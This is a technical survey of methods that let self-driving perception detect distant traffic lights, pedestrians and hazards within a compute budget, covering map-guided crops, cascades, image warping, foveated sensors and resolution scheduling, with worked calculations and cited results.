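Apollo's developers wanted to detect the color of traffic lights more than 100 m away, but found that one camera could not capture lights at every height and at junctions of every width. They used two cameras, with focal lengths of 25 mm and 6 mm. If both sensors have the same pixel spacing, a light is about 4.2 times as many pixels wide in the 25 mm camera's image as in the 6 mm camera's.

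Suppose both cameras have 3 µm pixels and take 1920 × 1200 images. At 100 m, a traffic-light lens 0.3 m across spans 25 pixels in the telephoto image and 6 in the wide one. But the telephoto camera covers only 13° horizontally, compared with 51° for the wide camera. If the light hangs 4 m above the camera, it leaves the top of the telephoto view when the car is 56 m away and the top of the wide view at 13 m.

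Apollo uses the camera with the longest focal length that can see all the relevant lights, and processes only that camera's image. The choice depends on the map and the car's pose, not on what the images contain, so the software can choose at intervals instead of for every frame. But if one of two lights falls outside the telephoto view, the software uses the wide image for both, and they appear smaller there. The telephoto lens also magnifies pose errors. A 1° error moves the light by 145 pixels in this example, so a crop with the same allowance for error has about 17 times as many pixels as one in the wide image.

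Some cars have more than two front cameras. The 2025 review *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* describes a set of three with ranges of 60, 150 and 250 m. It also mentions a Tesla patent for detecting objects only in selected regions, which the software could crop at higher resolution. The patent doesn't show whether Tesla's cars do this.

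### When the map or the position is wrong

An outdated map can cause two failures. If a city has removed a light, Apollo finds nothing in the crop and reports "unknown", which the car can treat as a reason to slow down. The more dangerous failure occurs when a light is missing from the map, either because the city has just added it or because it is a temporary light at roadworks. Apollo then makes no crop and gives no warning.

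Poor localisation can put the light outside the crop or bring a neighbouring light into it. Two lights 3 m apart are 50 pixels apart at 100 m in the 60° camera. If the predicted position is off by more than 25 pixels towards the neighbour, the wrong light is the closer match. A 1° direction error moves the predicted position by 29 pixels. A wider margin makes the crop less likely to miss the right light but more likely to include a wrong one.

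Reusing a recently detected colour helps when a lorry briefly hides the traffic light, but the light may have changed since. At 15 m/s, a car that relies on an old green for one second travels 15 m towards what may now be a red light. It is safer to let a stored green expire sooner than a stored red.

Another design searches the whole image first and uses the map afterwards. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that finds lights and reads their colours in one step, using several consecutive frames. The software then projects the mapped position of the relevant light into the image and picks the closest detected light within a set distance. On a low-cost chip that can perform 2 trillion operations a second, the three-frame version processed about 25 frames a second on Chinese street videos and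 11 on German ones. Systems that first searched the image for lights and then classified them managed less than 3. Map-guided crops avoid most of that search, so the comparison doesn't apply to them.

A full-frame search can also find lights that are missing from the map. Fan and colleagues use only detections near the mapped position, but an engineer could treat a confident detection with no map entry as a sign that the map is out of date.

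### Cascades: a coarse pass and a second look

Pedestrians and debris have no mapped positions, so a cascade searches for them in two stages. A detector first examines the shrunken frame and marks regions that may contain an object. The same detector or a more accurate one then examines those regions at full resolution.

A coarse pass at 960 × 600 uses 25% of the pixels in a 1920 × 1200 frame. Two full-resolution crops of 480 × 300 add 12.5%. The cascade therefore processes 37.5% as many pixels as a full-size pass.

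The cascade reduces running time by less than it reduces the number of pixels processed. The running times that Thavamani and colleagues measured at three input sizes closely fit a straight line of a fixed 23 ms plus 49 ms per million pixels. If the line also holds for small images, one crop takes 30 ms. The cascade then takes 111 ms if the GPU processes the crops one after the other, or 88 ms if it processes them together. A full-size pass takes 135 ms, so the cascade takes 65% to 82% as long to process 37.5% as many pixels.

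The cascade's recall is the product of the recall at each stage. If the coarse pass proposes 90% of distant objects and the second look confirms 95% of those, overall recall is

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or 85.5%.

Even a perfect second look could not raise the share of objects detected above 90%, because it does not cover the objects that the coarse pass missed. The coarse pass also tends to miss the same objects from one frame to the next.

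### Learning where to zoom

The most confident detections are not always the best places for a second look. A large, nearby pedestrian may score 0.9 at both resolutions, so a crop would add nothing. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Zoom-in Network for Fast Object Detection in Large Images*, defined the gain from looking again as

gain = |g − p_coarse| − |g − p_fine|.

Here g is 1 for a real pedestrian and 0 for anything else, and the two p values are the detector's confidence at each resolution. If a pedestrian scores 0.4 in the shrunken image and 0.9 at full size, the gain is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The gain can be negative, because the detector sometimes does worse on an enlarged object.

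One system runs a detector on a half-size image, and a second network predicts how much full resolution would improve each detection. A third network, trained with reinforcement learning, picks a series of windows to examine at full resolution. The reward falls as the windows get larger, because otherwise the network would tend to select the whole image.

| Test | Method | AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
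| Caltech driving images | Half size only | 32.2 | 123 ms |
| Caltech driving images | Full size | 49.3 | 304 ms |
| Caltech driving images | Zooming in | 50.3 | 243 ms |
| Web photographs | Half size only | 28.9 | 427 ms |
| Web photographs | Full size | 40.7 | 1,375 ms |
| Web photographs | Zooming in | 37.9 | 619 ms |

On the Caltech images, zooming in used at most 45% of the pixels but 80% of the processing time. The saving was larger on the web photographs, which were up to 2,000 pixels on the longer side.

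These results are weak evidence about distant pedestrians. Gao and colleagues left out Caltech pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall, and their "full-size" Caltech images were 640 × 480 pictures enlarged to 600 pixels on the shorter side. The web set had only 100 images. Their method also assigns zero gain to every pixel outside the coarse detector's boxes, so it will examine a pedestrian without a box only if a window chosen for something else happens to cover that part of the image.

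### Processing the urgent crop first

In a cascade, the detector can't process the full-resolution crop until the coarse pass has finished. *DNN-SAM* (Kang, Chung and colleagues, 2022) reverses this order by choosing the crop with lidar instead of a coarse detector. The software groups the lidar points into objects and divides each object's distance by the car's speed to estimate the time to collision. It cuts one crop, up to 256 × 256 pixels, around all the objects with a time to collision under 2 s. The detector processes this crop first, then the whole frame, shrunk to whatever size fits the time left. The software then merges the two sets of boxes.

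On an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier, the YOLOv3 detector took 183 ms on average for a 608 × 608 image and 38 ms for a 256 × 256 one. Finding the crop with lidar took 2.4 ms on average. The longest times for finding the crop, setting up the task and running the detector add up to 57 ms.

The crop's limited size makes it possible to check in advance whether several cameras can share one chip. If C is the longest time a crop task takes and T is the interval between a camera's frames, every crop meets its deadline when

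(largest C) / (smallest T) + the sum of C/T over all cameras ≤ 1.

The first term allows for a crop that arrives just after the chip has started another task that it can't interrupt. For two cameras at 7 and 3 frames a second, the total is 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.17 = 0.97, so both fit. A third camera at 3 frames a second would raise the total to 1.14. But C is only the longest of 1,000 timed runs, not a proven limit.

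With the same two cameras, processing full frames at 608 × 608 reached only 2.4 frames a second per camera and missed both deadlines. Kang and colleagues therefore compared their system with one that shrank every frame enough to finish on time.

| Score on KITTI | Shrunken frames | Crop first, then shrunken frame |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in the urgent region | 5.7 | 21.0 |
| Pedestrians in the urgent region | 14.4 | 29.3 |
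| All cars | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| All pedestrians | 34.8 | 45.4 |

The urgent-region scores look low partly because they count detections in the region against all the labelled objects in the image. In a braking test, a one-tenth-scale car moving at 0.8 m/s had 1.5 m in which to stop. It stopped after 1.0 m on average with the crop and 1.7 m without it.

The 2 s limit suits town speeds better than motorway speeds. A car at 60 km/h travels 33 m in 2 s and needs 31 m to stop, assuming a 0.5 s delay and braking at 6 m/s². At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it travels 60 m in 2 s but needs 90 m to stop. The limit at that speed would have to be at least 3 s, plus the time the detector needs to find and confirm the hazard.

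### Low thresholds and crowded scenes

A coarse pass can use a lower confidence threshold than an ordinary detector because the second look will reject most of the false alarms. *CF-DETR* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) accepts coarse detections with a confidence above 0.8, looks again at those between 0.05 and 0.8, and treats anything lower as background.

Lowering the threshold produces more crops. Suppose it raises the share of distant objects proposed from 80% to 90% and the average number of crops from two to five. If the second look confirms 95% of the proposed objects, overall recall rises from 76% to 85.5%, while the share of pixels processed rises from 37.5% to 56%. The extra regions can also cause more false alarms. If the second look wrongly confirms 1% of empty regions, five empty regions per frame at 20 frames a second produce an average of one false alarm every second. Requiring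 repeated detections would remove many of these but would also delay real detections.

Crowds are the worst case for timing, because the coarse pass may mark a region for almost every person. By the straight-line estimate above, a cascade that processes three crops one at a time takes 141 ms, longer than a full-size pass. If the GPU processes all the crops together, the cascade becomes slower than a full-size pass at nine crops. The cascade can therefore miss a deadline on a busy street even if its average time is within that deadline.

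On a Jetson Orin, Shin and colleagues' detector took 129 ms with the image divided into 795 patches and 226 ms with 11,394. A cascade that starts with the coarse version therefore has only 97 ms for its second pass before it becomes slower than processing the whole image at the fine setting. On the hardest frames, their method selected fewer than 6,000 fine patches, and the selected regions covered nearly all the labelled objects.

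Cascades handle the deadline by guaranteeing time only for the coarse pass. They process full-resolution crops if time remains. This protects the detection of large, nearby objects, but in a crowded scene the distant ones may not get a second pass. The software must cap the number of crops and rank the regions so that it drops the least important ones.

The edges of crops also cut through objects. If a crop shows only 30% of a car, the box around that part has an intersection over union of 0.30 with the coarse pass's box around the whole car. Ordinary merging software would keep both boxes and report two cars. Kang and colleagues instead divide the shared area by the area of the cut-off box, which gives 1.0 here and correctly identifies the duplicate. Pham and colleagues run the detector again on a larger crop when an edge cuts through an object that could affect braking. Without this step,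 their braking score, which combines missed and unnecessary braking, fell by 5 to 7 points on a scale of 100.

### Can super-resolution recover lost detail?

Super-resolution uses a neural network to enlarge an image and fill in plausible edges and textures. Naj, Vaishnav and Bhattacharya, in *How Far is too Far?* (2026), apply it only to distant parts of the scene. They get distances from two side-by-side cameras, since nearby objects shift more between the two images than distant ones. The software cuts tiles around objects more than 40 m away, enlarges them to four times their width and height, and runs a large YOLO detector on them. A smaller detector processes the original 640 × 360 frame.

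The software uses a score to turn super-resolution on only in suitable scenes. The score is higher for straight roads, light traffic and good visibility, where distant objects are more likely to be in view. Enlarging only the selected tiles took 40 ms, compared with 120 ms for the whole frame.

The total time is less clear. Naj and colleagues report an average of 80 ms per frame, against 136 ms for SAHI, a method that cuts the whole image into overlapping tiles. But their breakdown by stage adds up to 189 ms, including 80 ms for measuring distance. Running the two detectors side by side would shorten this to about 156 ms, still slower than SAHI. These times are for a desktop GPU.

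The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. The paper reports 27% more correct detections than SAHI between 50 and 100 m, and 35% more beyond 100 m. But it groups the new system's detections by distance and SAHI's by object size, so readers can't check either figure against the published counts. In total, the new system made 1,178 correct detections and SAHI made 862. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms each produced.

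Super-resolution can't recover detail that the small image no longer contains. Many different scenes can shrink to the same picture. For example, averaging four pixels gives 50 if one has a brightness of 200 and the others are black, and also if all four have a brightness of 50. A network that receives only the 50 has to guess which was true from patterns in its training images. Information theory states this as a general limit. If X is the scene, Y the small image and Z the enlarged version made from Y alone, then

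I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another.

The enlarged image can still help a detector. A pedestrian 100 m from a 60° camera with a 640-pixel-wide image is about 9 pixels tall. After enlargement, the pedestrian is 38 pixels tall and covers more of the detector's grid cells, so the detector makes better use of the evidence in the original 9 rows. But the network that enlarges the image may make a blurred post look like a pedestrian, or smooth a real pedestrian into the background. A crop from a 1920-pixel-wide image would show the pedestrian at 28 pixels tall, all measured by the camera.

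Cropping the original image is therefore the better choice when the camera recorded more pixels than the detector used. Super-resolution makes more sense when the sensor has too few pixels. An engineer can test whether super-resolution adds anything by running the same detector on tiles enlarged by super-resolution and on tiles enlarged by an ordinary bicubic filter, then comparing recall and false alarms. Naj and colleagues did not report this comparison.

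### Finding what the coarse pass missed

Lowering the threshold can't recover an object that produced no response in the coarse pass, so the system needs another way to choose which regions to process at full resolution.

**A fixed crop around the horizon.** On a flat road, distant objects appear in a narrow band. If the 60° camera is 1.4 m above the road, a 1.7 m pedestrian at 60 m extends from 39 pixels below the horizon to 8 above it, and one farther away stays within that range. Allowing for a 1° tilt of the car and a 2% change in slope adds 62 pixels on each side, for a total height of 171 pixels. A 1920 × 200 strip covers this with 16.7% of the frame's pixels. Adding the half-size pass brings the pixel count to 41.7% of the full frame, slightly more than the cascade with two crops, and it stays the same in a crowd. The strip can miss hazards beyond a steep crest or dip, and traffic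 lights hanging above it need their own crops.

In *SimPB++*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested fixed crops in a network that locates objects in three dimensions. They added enlarged crops from the front and rear cameras as if the crops were images from extra cameras. On Argoverse 2, with objects up to 150 m away, average precision rose from 21.6 to 23.3, while speed on a desktop RTX 4090 fell from 6.2 to 4.9 frames a second. Adding crops from every camera raised precision to 24.9 and lowered speed to 4.0 frames a second. The front and rear crops added about 43 ms per frame, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 1.3 m.

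**Regular full-resolution checks.** Processing every tenth frame at full resolution would find some of the missed objects, but would delay the results for those frames. The computer can instead divide the frame into eight tiles of 480 × 600 pixels and process one with each new image, which adds 12.5% of the frame's pixels each time. At 20 images a second, the system checks every part of the scene once every 0.4 s, or every 12 m at 30 m/s. This is frequent enough for a pedestrian standing far ahead, but not for a child who runs out close to the car. The tiles should overlap so that their edges don't always cut through the same objects, though this adds some computation.

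**Radar, lidar or an event camera** can locate objects that the shrunken image doesn't show. Suppose the coarse pass misses 10% of distant objects and radar independently misses 30%. Together they miss only 3%. If a second look confirms 95% of the objects found, adding radar raises overall recall from 85.5% to 92%. In practice, both sensors will often miss the same objects, because a small, distant person is hard for either to detect.

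*Event-based Selective Attention for Multi-resolution Fast Region of Interest (ROI) Detection* (2026) describes a method that uses low-resolution data from an event camera to choose regions to examine more closely, with a time resolution of 1 ms. Such a camera should be good at spotting someone crossing the road, but it is less suited to detecting a stationary pedestrian straight ahead, whose image barely changes as the car approaches.

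Pham and colleagues choose crops where an unseen object would change the car's action. Their software adds an imaginary vehicle at many positions on the road ahead and checks whether the braking controller would respond. It then runs the detector at higher resolution on the area covering the positions where it would. It also rechecks the detections that led to the current decision, since a false one might be causing the car to brake. If the action changes, the software repeats the process.

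On three driving datasets, this method found 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking and that the coarse pass had missed. The same crops placed at random found only 8% to 18%. In total, the method processed 6% to 8% as many pixels as the camera captured, because the coarse images were only 320 pixels wide and the crops came from a frame resized to 960. A detector that processed the whole 960-pixel frame also missed many of the remaining objects. Pedestrians and cyclists were harder to find, at 24% to 45%.

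Searching the whole image with SAHI found more hazards than the planner-guided method but caused more false braking. Averaged over the datasets, SAHI responded to 72% of the episodes that required braking, and 41% of its braking episodes were necessary. The planner-guided method responded to 65%, and 64% of its braking was necessary.

It also did well in a closed-loop test on 155 simulated routes, each driven three times. Preventable collisions occurred in 0.4% of drives, compared with 1.7% when the detector used 512-pixel-wide frames and 1.1% with 960-pixel-wide ones. With so few collisions, these differences are uncertain. The drop in unnecessary hard braking, from 3.9 times per drive with the 512-pixel frames to 3.1, is stronger evidence.

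The planner can aim crops only at places it treats as important. In the main tests, the braking controller considered objects up to 80 m away and within 1.2 m of the centre of the car's path. At 30 m/s the car needs 90 m to stop, so the crops would come too late for a stationary hazard. The controller also would not aim a crop at a child waiting at the kerb, though a planner that predicts people's movements might.

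## Giving distant objects more of the image

Each full-resolution crop adds work for the detector, and the software then has to merge the results. Warping instead fits the extra detail into one small image by sampling the camera image densely where distant objects are likely to be and sparsely elsewhere. The network's input stays the same size, for example 960 × 600 pixels, but distant objects cover more of it.

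Distant pedestrians occupy only a small part of a road image. In the 60° example camera, those at least 60 m away stay within a band of 171 rows around the horizon, even with some tilt and slope. If a 600-row image keeps that band at full height, the camera's other 1,029 rows must fit into 429, so they shrink to 0.42 of their height instead of 0.5. If the middle 480 columns also keep their full width, the columns on either side shrink to a third of theirs. Nearby objects usually still have enough pixels after this shrinking. For example, a child 1 m tall and 10 m ahead would be at least 69 pixels tall.

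This scheme works poorly for traffic lights. A light 4 m above the camera is 74 pixels above the horizon at 90 m, just outside the band, and it rises in the image as the car approaches. The light would get fewer rows than in a plain half-size image.

### Sampling a row unevenly

FOVEA, the method that Thavamani and colleagues proposed, calculates where in the camera image to sample for each position x in the small image. In one dimension, the formula is

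T⁻¹(x) = ∫ S(x′) k(x′, x) x′ dx′ / ∫ S(x′) k(x′, x) dx′.

T is the warp from the camera image to the small one, and T⁻¹ is its inverse. x′ runs over all positions in the camera image, on the same scale as x. S(x′) is the saliency, which is higher where the image needs more detail. The kernel k(x′, x) gives more weight to positions near x, and in FOVEA it is a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The result is a weighted average of nearby positions, so the sampling points shift towards salient areas.

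Suppose a row of nine pixels, numbered 0 to 8, has to shrink to five. Plain downscaling could sample it at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. A distant pedestrian is at pixel 4, which has a saliency of 4, while every other pixel has 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the kernel here is 1 for pixels up to two away and 0 beyond that. The sampling point at 2 then moves to

(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 4) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 22/8 = 2.75.

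By symmetry, the point at 6 moves to 5.25, and the point at 4 stays in place. The points around the pedestrian are now 1.25 pixels apart instead of 2, which makes the pedestrian 1.6 times as wide in the small image.

At the ends of the row, the kernel has pixels on only one side. At position 0, it covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, whose average position is 1. The first sampling point would therefore move to 1 and the last to 7, cutting off the edges of the picture, where a child might be stepping off the kerb. FOVEA prevents this by mirroring the saliency map at its edges. The kernel at 0 then also covers reflected pixels at −1 and −2, so the average is 0 and the point stays at the edge.

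The final sampling points are 0, 2.75, 4, 5.25 and 8. FOVEA's bilinear filter has a fixed width, so it skips pixels 1 and 7.

The detector draws its boxes on the warped image, and the same formula converts their edges back to camera positions. In the example, a box from 2 to 6 becomes a box from 2.75 to 5.25. FOVEA warps the horizontal and vertical directions separately, so upright rectangles stay upright. But magnifying one object also stretches everything else in its rows and columns.

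### What FOVEA gained at half size

FOVEA builds its saliency map from boxes:

S = 1/K² + a Σ N(cᵢ, b · diag(wᵢ, hᵢ)).

N is a two-dimensional bell curve centred on box i, which has centre cᵢ, width wᵢ and height hᵢ. The settings a and b control the curves' strength and spread, and K is the kernel size. The constant 1/K² prevents extreme warps. Every curve has the same total saliency, so a small box produces a narrower, higher peak than a large one.

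The boxes can come from the whole training set, which gives a fixed prior that warps every image the same way. They can also come from the detections in the previous frame, so that the warp follows the traffic. The table compares both with plain downscaling on Argoverse-HD at a scale factor of 0.5, after retraining the detector for each method.

| Method | AP | Small objects | Large objects | Traffic lights | Latency |
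|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain downscaling | 24.2 | 4.9 | 50.9 | 23.3 | 50.9 ms |
| Fixed prior | 26.7 | 8.2 | 54.1 | 22.0 | 50.8 ms |
| Previous frame, a and b set by hand | 28.0 | 10.4 | 54.5 | 24.3 | 52.2 ms |
| Previous frame, a and b learned | 28.1 | 10.3 | 54.1 | 23.6 | 50.5 ms |

With learned settings, the warp more than doubled small-object AP with no measurable added latency. Plain downscaling needed a scale factor of 0.75 to reach a small-object AP of 11.6, which took 36 ms longer. But the larger plain image also raised traffic-light AP to 30.8, while the warp barely changed it, possibly because lights often hang above the band where most other objects appear.

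Even before the detector was retrained on warped images, warping guided by boxes from the previous frame raised its average precision (AP) from 21.5 to 24.1.

In the streaming test, which counts delay as error, FOVEA reached an AP of 23.0 on a GTX 1080 Ti, compared with the earlier record of 17.8. Warping accounted for only 1.8 points of that gain, faster code for 1.5, and training on driving images for 1.9.

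### Unwarping for segmentation and 3D detection

Converting the corners of a box works for flat boxes, but not for networks that label every pixel or place boxes in three dimensions. *Learning to Zoom and Unzoom* (Thavamani, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that instead reverses the warp inside the network. The network extracts features from the warped image, and the software moves them back to their normal layout before the final layers process them.

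FOVEA's formula has no known simple inverse, so the newer method calculates the warp at a few points and joins them with straight lines. In the toy row, camera position 3 is a fifth of the way from 2.75 to 4, so its features come from a fifth of the way from small-image position 2 to 4, which is 2.4. The method uses the same straight lines in both directions, so the warp and its reversal cancel out.

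The next table gives results for a fixed prior on three sets of driving images. The segmentation score is the average overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class. The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction, speed and other attributes.

| Task | Input | Plain downscaling | Warped and unwarped | Added latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D boxes, Argoverse-HD | scale 0.5 | 22.6 | 25.2 | 0.4 ms |
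| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 256 × 256 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 2.3 ms |
| 3D boxes, nuScenes | scale 0.5 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 0.4 ms |

For 3D boxes, warped images at a scale factor of 0.75 scored 31.8 and took 60 ms, while unwarped full-size images scored 31.2 and took 89 ms. In segmentation, warping raised the score for people from 59.3 to 61.5 at 256 × 256 but lowered it slightly, from 72.7 to 72.4, at 512 × 512. The warp also caused some misses, including a nearby black car and objects at the edge of the image.

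When the researchers first shrank the images to half size and then warped them without shrinking them further, AP was still 24.8, so most of the gain in 2D detection did not come from keeping more camera detail. It probably came from enlarging objects so that they covered more of the network's grid cells. Detail may matter more for hazards only a few pixels tall.

### The feedback risk

A fixed prior works only if the new camera's view resembles the one in the training data. Thavamani and colleagues tested FOVEA on BDD100K, a set of driving videos from other cities, without further training. At half size, the fixed prior from Argoverse-HD lowered AP from 15.1 to 13.7, while the previous-frame prior raised it to 16.4, even though the labelled frames were 0.2 s apart.

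But an object that the detector has never found adds nothing to the previous-frame saliency map, so it gets no magnification. Magnifying other objects can even make it smaller. Suppose the detector finds a distant pedestrian with probability q in a frame without magnification, and with probability p once it has found the pedestrian in the frame before. If nothing else changes, the share of frames with a detection settles at

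q / (1 − p + q).

For q = 0.05 and p = 0.8, the share is 20%. The first detection takes 20 frames on average, or 1 s at 20 frames a second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 30 m. If magnifying other traffic lowers q to 0.02, the average wait grows to 2.5 s and the distance to 75 m. If q is zero, the detector never finds the pedestrian, however high p is.

Training can hide this problem. *Learning to Zoom and Unzoom* initially trained its previous-frame version with slightly shifted ground-truth boxes instead of real detections, so the warp magnified every labelled object. A detector trained only this way scored 22.8 at half size, almost the same as with plain downscaling. Using the detector's own output for the last third of training raised the score to 25.3.

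The previous-frame version also needed settings suited to the input size. With settings chosen at half size, it scored 26.5 at a scale factor of 0.75, below both plain downscaling (29.5) and the fixed prior (30.8).

An engineer can reduce the feedback risk by regularly processing an unwarped frame or by adding a fixed prior to the previous detections. An equal mix of the two priors lowered FOVEA's AP on Argoverse-HD from 28.0 to 27.2. That drop may be acceptable if the detector finds new hazards sooner, which AP does not measure.

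### Using the geometry of the road

The shape of the road can show where distant objects will appear before the detector finds any. Ghosh, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Learned Two-Plane Perspective Prior based Image Resampling for Efficient Object Detection*, treat the road as a flat plane. Its parallel edges meet in the image at a vanishing point. The method first sets the saliency in an overhead view of the road:

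S(z) = e^(ν(z/h − 1)).

z is the distance up the overhead view, from 0 at the near end to h at the far end, and training sets ν. For ν = 2, the far end has about 7.4 times the saliency of the near end. The software projects this map into the camera image and then warps the rows and columns separately, as FOVEA does. A second plane above the horizon protects traffic lights and tall objects.

| Warp on Argoverse-HD, scale 0.5 | AP | Small objects | Traffic lights | Stop signs | Buses |
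|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOVEA, previous frame, learned | 28.1 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 45.4 |
| Road plane only | 29.1 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 46.2 | 33.7 |
| Road plane and upper plane | 30.8 | 14.5 | 24.1 | 35.9 | 35.9 |

Using the road plane alone gave the best small-object score, but it squashed traffic lights so much that their average precision (AP) fell to less than half of what plain downscaling achieved. Adding the upper plane restored the traffic-light AP, but buses still scored almost nine points lower than with plain downscaling.

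The two-plane warp also raised latency, from 78 to 105 ms on a Titan X GPU. A car at 30 m/s travels 0.8 m in the extra 27 ms. Plain images at a scale factor of 0.75 took 142 ms and had a lower AP, 29.2. In the streaming test on the same GPU, the two-plane method scored 30.0 and FOVEA 24.1.

Ghosh and colleagues point out that methods based on previous detections can't handle new objects coming into view, but their tracking results suggest that the average harm is limited. With plain downscaling, 35.6% of objects were "mostly lost", meaning the system tracked them for less than a fifth of the time they were present. The previous-frame warp cut this to 28.4% and the two-plane warp to 28.9%. These averages don't show how far away the system first detected a pedestrian.

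A warp based on geometry may enlarge the wrong part of the image when the car turns or approaches a crest, because the distant road appears in a different place. Using an average vanishing point instead of one estimated from the images lowered AP from 30.8 to 29.6. Engineers should test bends and hills separately, because straight, level roads can dominate the average score.

The method can adapt to a new camera without human labels. The researchers used a detector's full-size results on BDD100K as labels to train the half-size version. Average precision (AP) rose from 15.3, for a plain detector trained on everyday photographs, to 20.9. The plain detector had not been trained on BDD100K images, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the warp.

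### Selective sensors and foveated encoders

Warping a captured image saves computation in the network, but the camera still has to read out every pixel. In *Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception*, Xiao, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) built a prototype around a 200-megapixel sensor that can output a coarse view of the whole scene and a detailed window at the same time. A detector finds objects in the coarse view, a motion model predicts where they will be, and a small network chooses the next window. The prototype ran at 30 frames a second while reading about 6% of the sensor area at full resolution.

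In the test closest to driving, the system read text in videos from a moving car, with simulated sensor readout. Using one-eighth of the pixels, it read 26.4% of the text items correctly, compared with 33.3% for full-resolution video, 6.7% for shrunken frames, and 24.8% for full-size frames at a lower frame rate. The large advantage over shrinking is encouraging for small objects, but Xiao and colleagues did not test hazard detection. They note that sudden events reduce the benefit of predicting where to look.

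*Event-based Selective Attention for Multi-resolution Fast Region of Interest (ROI) Detection* uses driving recordings to test a method that chooses regions from event-camera data. At full resolution, 71% of the chosen regions overlapped a labelled object, and 57% still did when the researchers merged each block of 16 × 16 pixels into one. But pedestrians made up 22% of the labelled objects and only 6% to 15% of the chosen regions, partly because the method uses square regions and people are tall and narrow. The method chooses only one region at a time, and the researchers simulated the multi-resolution sensor.

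The foveated encoder in *Active Vision Transformers* (Fry, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea inside a vision transformer, using small patches near a chosen point and larger ones farther away. The patches are 16 to 128 pixels wide, and each is averaged down to 16 × 16 values. A 720 × 720 image needs 97 patches on average instead of 2,025. The encoder also stores features from earlier frames, so it can build up detail as the chosen point moves. It ran 7 to 10 times faster than the original encoder on a phone, a desktop processor and a small Jetson computer, but only 2.5 to 3.5 times faster on desktop GPUs. With one chosen point, it kept 70% to 90% of the original's performance.

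Fry and colleagues tested segmentation, depth estimation and other general vision tasks, not driving. In some tests, an object tracker controlled where the system looked, which would bring back the feedback risk in a car. *FAVE* (Mukherjee and Roy, 2026) relies on other software to choose the region. Its encoder correctly classified 50.5% of photographed objects no more than 96 pixels across, compared with 41.1% for a standard encoder that enlarged each crop to a fixed size. The FAVE encoder needed about a thirteenth of the computation. However, the crops came from the true object boxes, and the tests did not include driving.

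*ConDenseDrive* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an efficient encoder on end-to-end driving. The encoder compresses redundant image patches, which doubled the speed and improved planning. The network's own summary of the scene guides the compression, so the system does not have to choose a point to look at.

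## Changing resolution while driving

A fixed input size has to suit the hardest scenes, so the car does just as much computing on an empty road. Software can instead change the resolution as the scene changes. Some methods resize whole frames, while others divide each frame into regions and set how often and in how much detail the detector processes each one.

InfoQ, a software news site, describes a simple version. On a highway, driving systems often reduce the resolution or frame rate of the side cameras and favour the long-range sensors at the front. In a city, they favour the wide and side views. This rule depends only on the type of road, so it can't adjust when something difficult to detect suddenly appears in one side camera's view.

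### Sharing a deadline among cameras

Shrinking images reduces detection accuracy far more in some driving videos than in others. In *RTScale*, Heo, Jeong and Kim (2022) ran the YOLOv4 detector on KITTI driving videos at widths from 1,024 down to 512 pixels. Average precision (AP) at a required overlap of 0.50 fell by 9.95 points in one video sequence and hardly at all in another. Their example image from a sensitive sequence shows pedestrians, while the one from a less sensitive sequence shows only cars.

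RTScale adds a small network to the detector that predicts how sensitive each image is to shrinking:

ρ = F1 at the largest size / F1 at the smallest size.

Heo and colleagues used F1, which is 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall), because AP is calculated over a whole dataset, not a single image. If F1 is 0.9 at the largest size and 0.6 at the smallest, ρ is 1.5. The added network reuses features the detector has already extracted, so it needs only a few layers. Its prediction for the current frame sets the size of the next one, on the assumption that consecutive frames look alike.

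With five sizes, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 5 (largest), the expected loss at size k is

loss = ρ^((5 − k)/4),

where 1 means no loss. The scheduler starts with every image at the largest size. It then finds the image that would have the lowest loss after shrinking by one step, shrinks it, and repeats this until the total processing time fits the deadline.

Suppose three cameras share a 60 ms deadline. Processing an image at full size takes 24 ms, and each step down in size saves 2 ms. Three full-size images would take 72 ms, so the scheduler has to shrink them by six steps in total. The table compares the sizes it chooses with giving all three images the same size.

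| Camera | ρ | Width with RTScale | Expected drop in F1 | Equal width | Expected drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 1.5 | 1,024 | 0% | 768 | 18% |
| Left | 1.1 | 768 | 5% | 768 | 5% |
| Right | 1.05 | 512 | 5% | 768 | 2% |

In tests with three video streams on one desktop GPU, RTScale and the method using equal image sizes both met every deadline, but RTScale's AP was up to 10.4 points higher. The advantage was usually larger when the deadline was tight, because each reduction in size lowers accuracy more when the images are already small. In the most sensitive sequence, AP differed by 0.83 points between widths of 1,024 and 896 pixels, but by 5.48 points between 768 and 640. When the deadline changed at random between 50 and 70 ms, RTScale scored 88.7, compared with 85.1 for equal sizes.

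The predicted sensitivities were off by 17% on average on KITTI and 21% on BDD100K. With a single GPU, these errors lowered AP by at most 1.8 points compared with using the true sensitivities. The scheduler compares images with one another, so it can still choose well if it overestimates every image's sensitivity.

Heo and colleagues had no suitable recordings from several cameras on one car, so they divided single-camera videos into three artificial streams. The test therefore doesn't show how much sensitivity differs among a real car's cameras.

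RTScale also treats every image, and every object in it, as equally important. Suppose shrinking an image with 20 objects makes the detector miss one distant pedestrian. If the detector finds the rest and raises no false alarms, F1 falls from 1 to 0.97, and ρ is about 1.03. If shrinking an image with three objects makes the detector miss one parked car, F1 falls to 0.80 and ρ is 1.25. The scheduler would therefore shrink the image with the pedestrian first.

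### One driving model with two input sizes

Weng and Yun tested switching resolution in a closed loop. They started from World on Rails, a published end-to-end model that takes one camera image and the car's speed and outputs driving commands. Their version accepts images at 0.75 and 1.0 times the scale of the original model's input.

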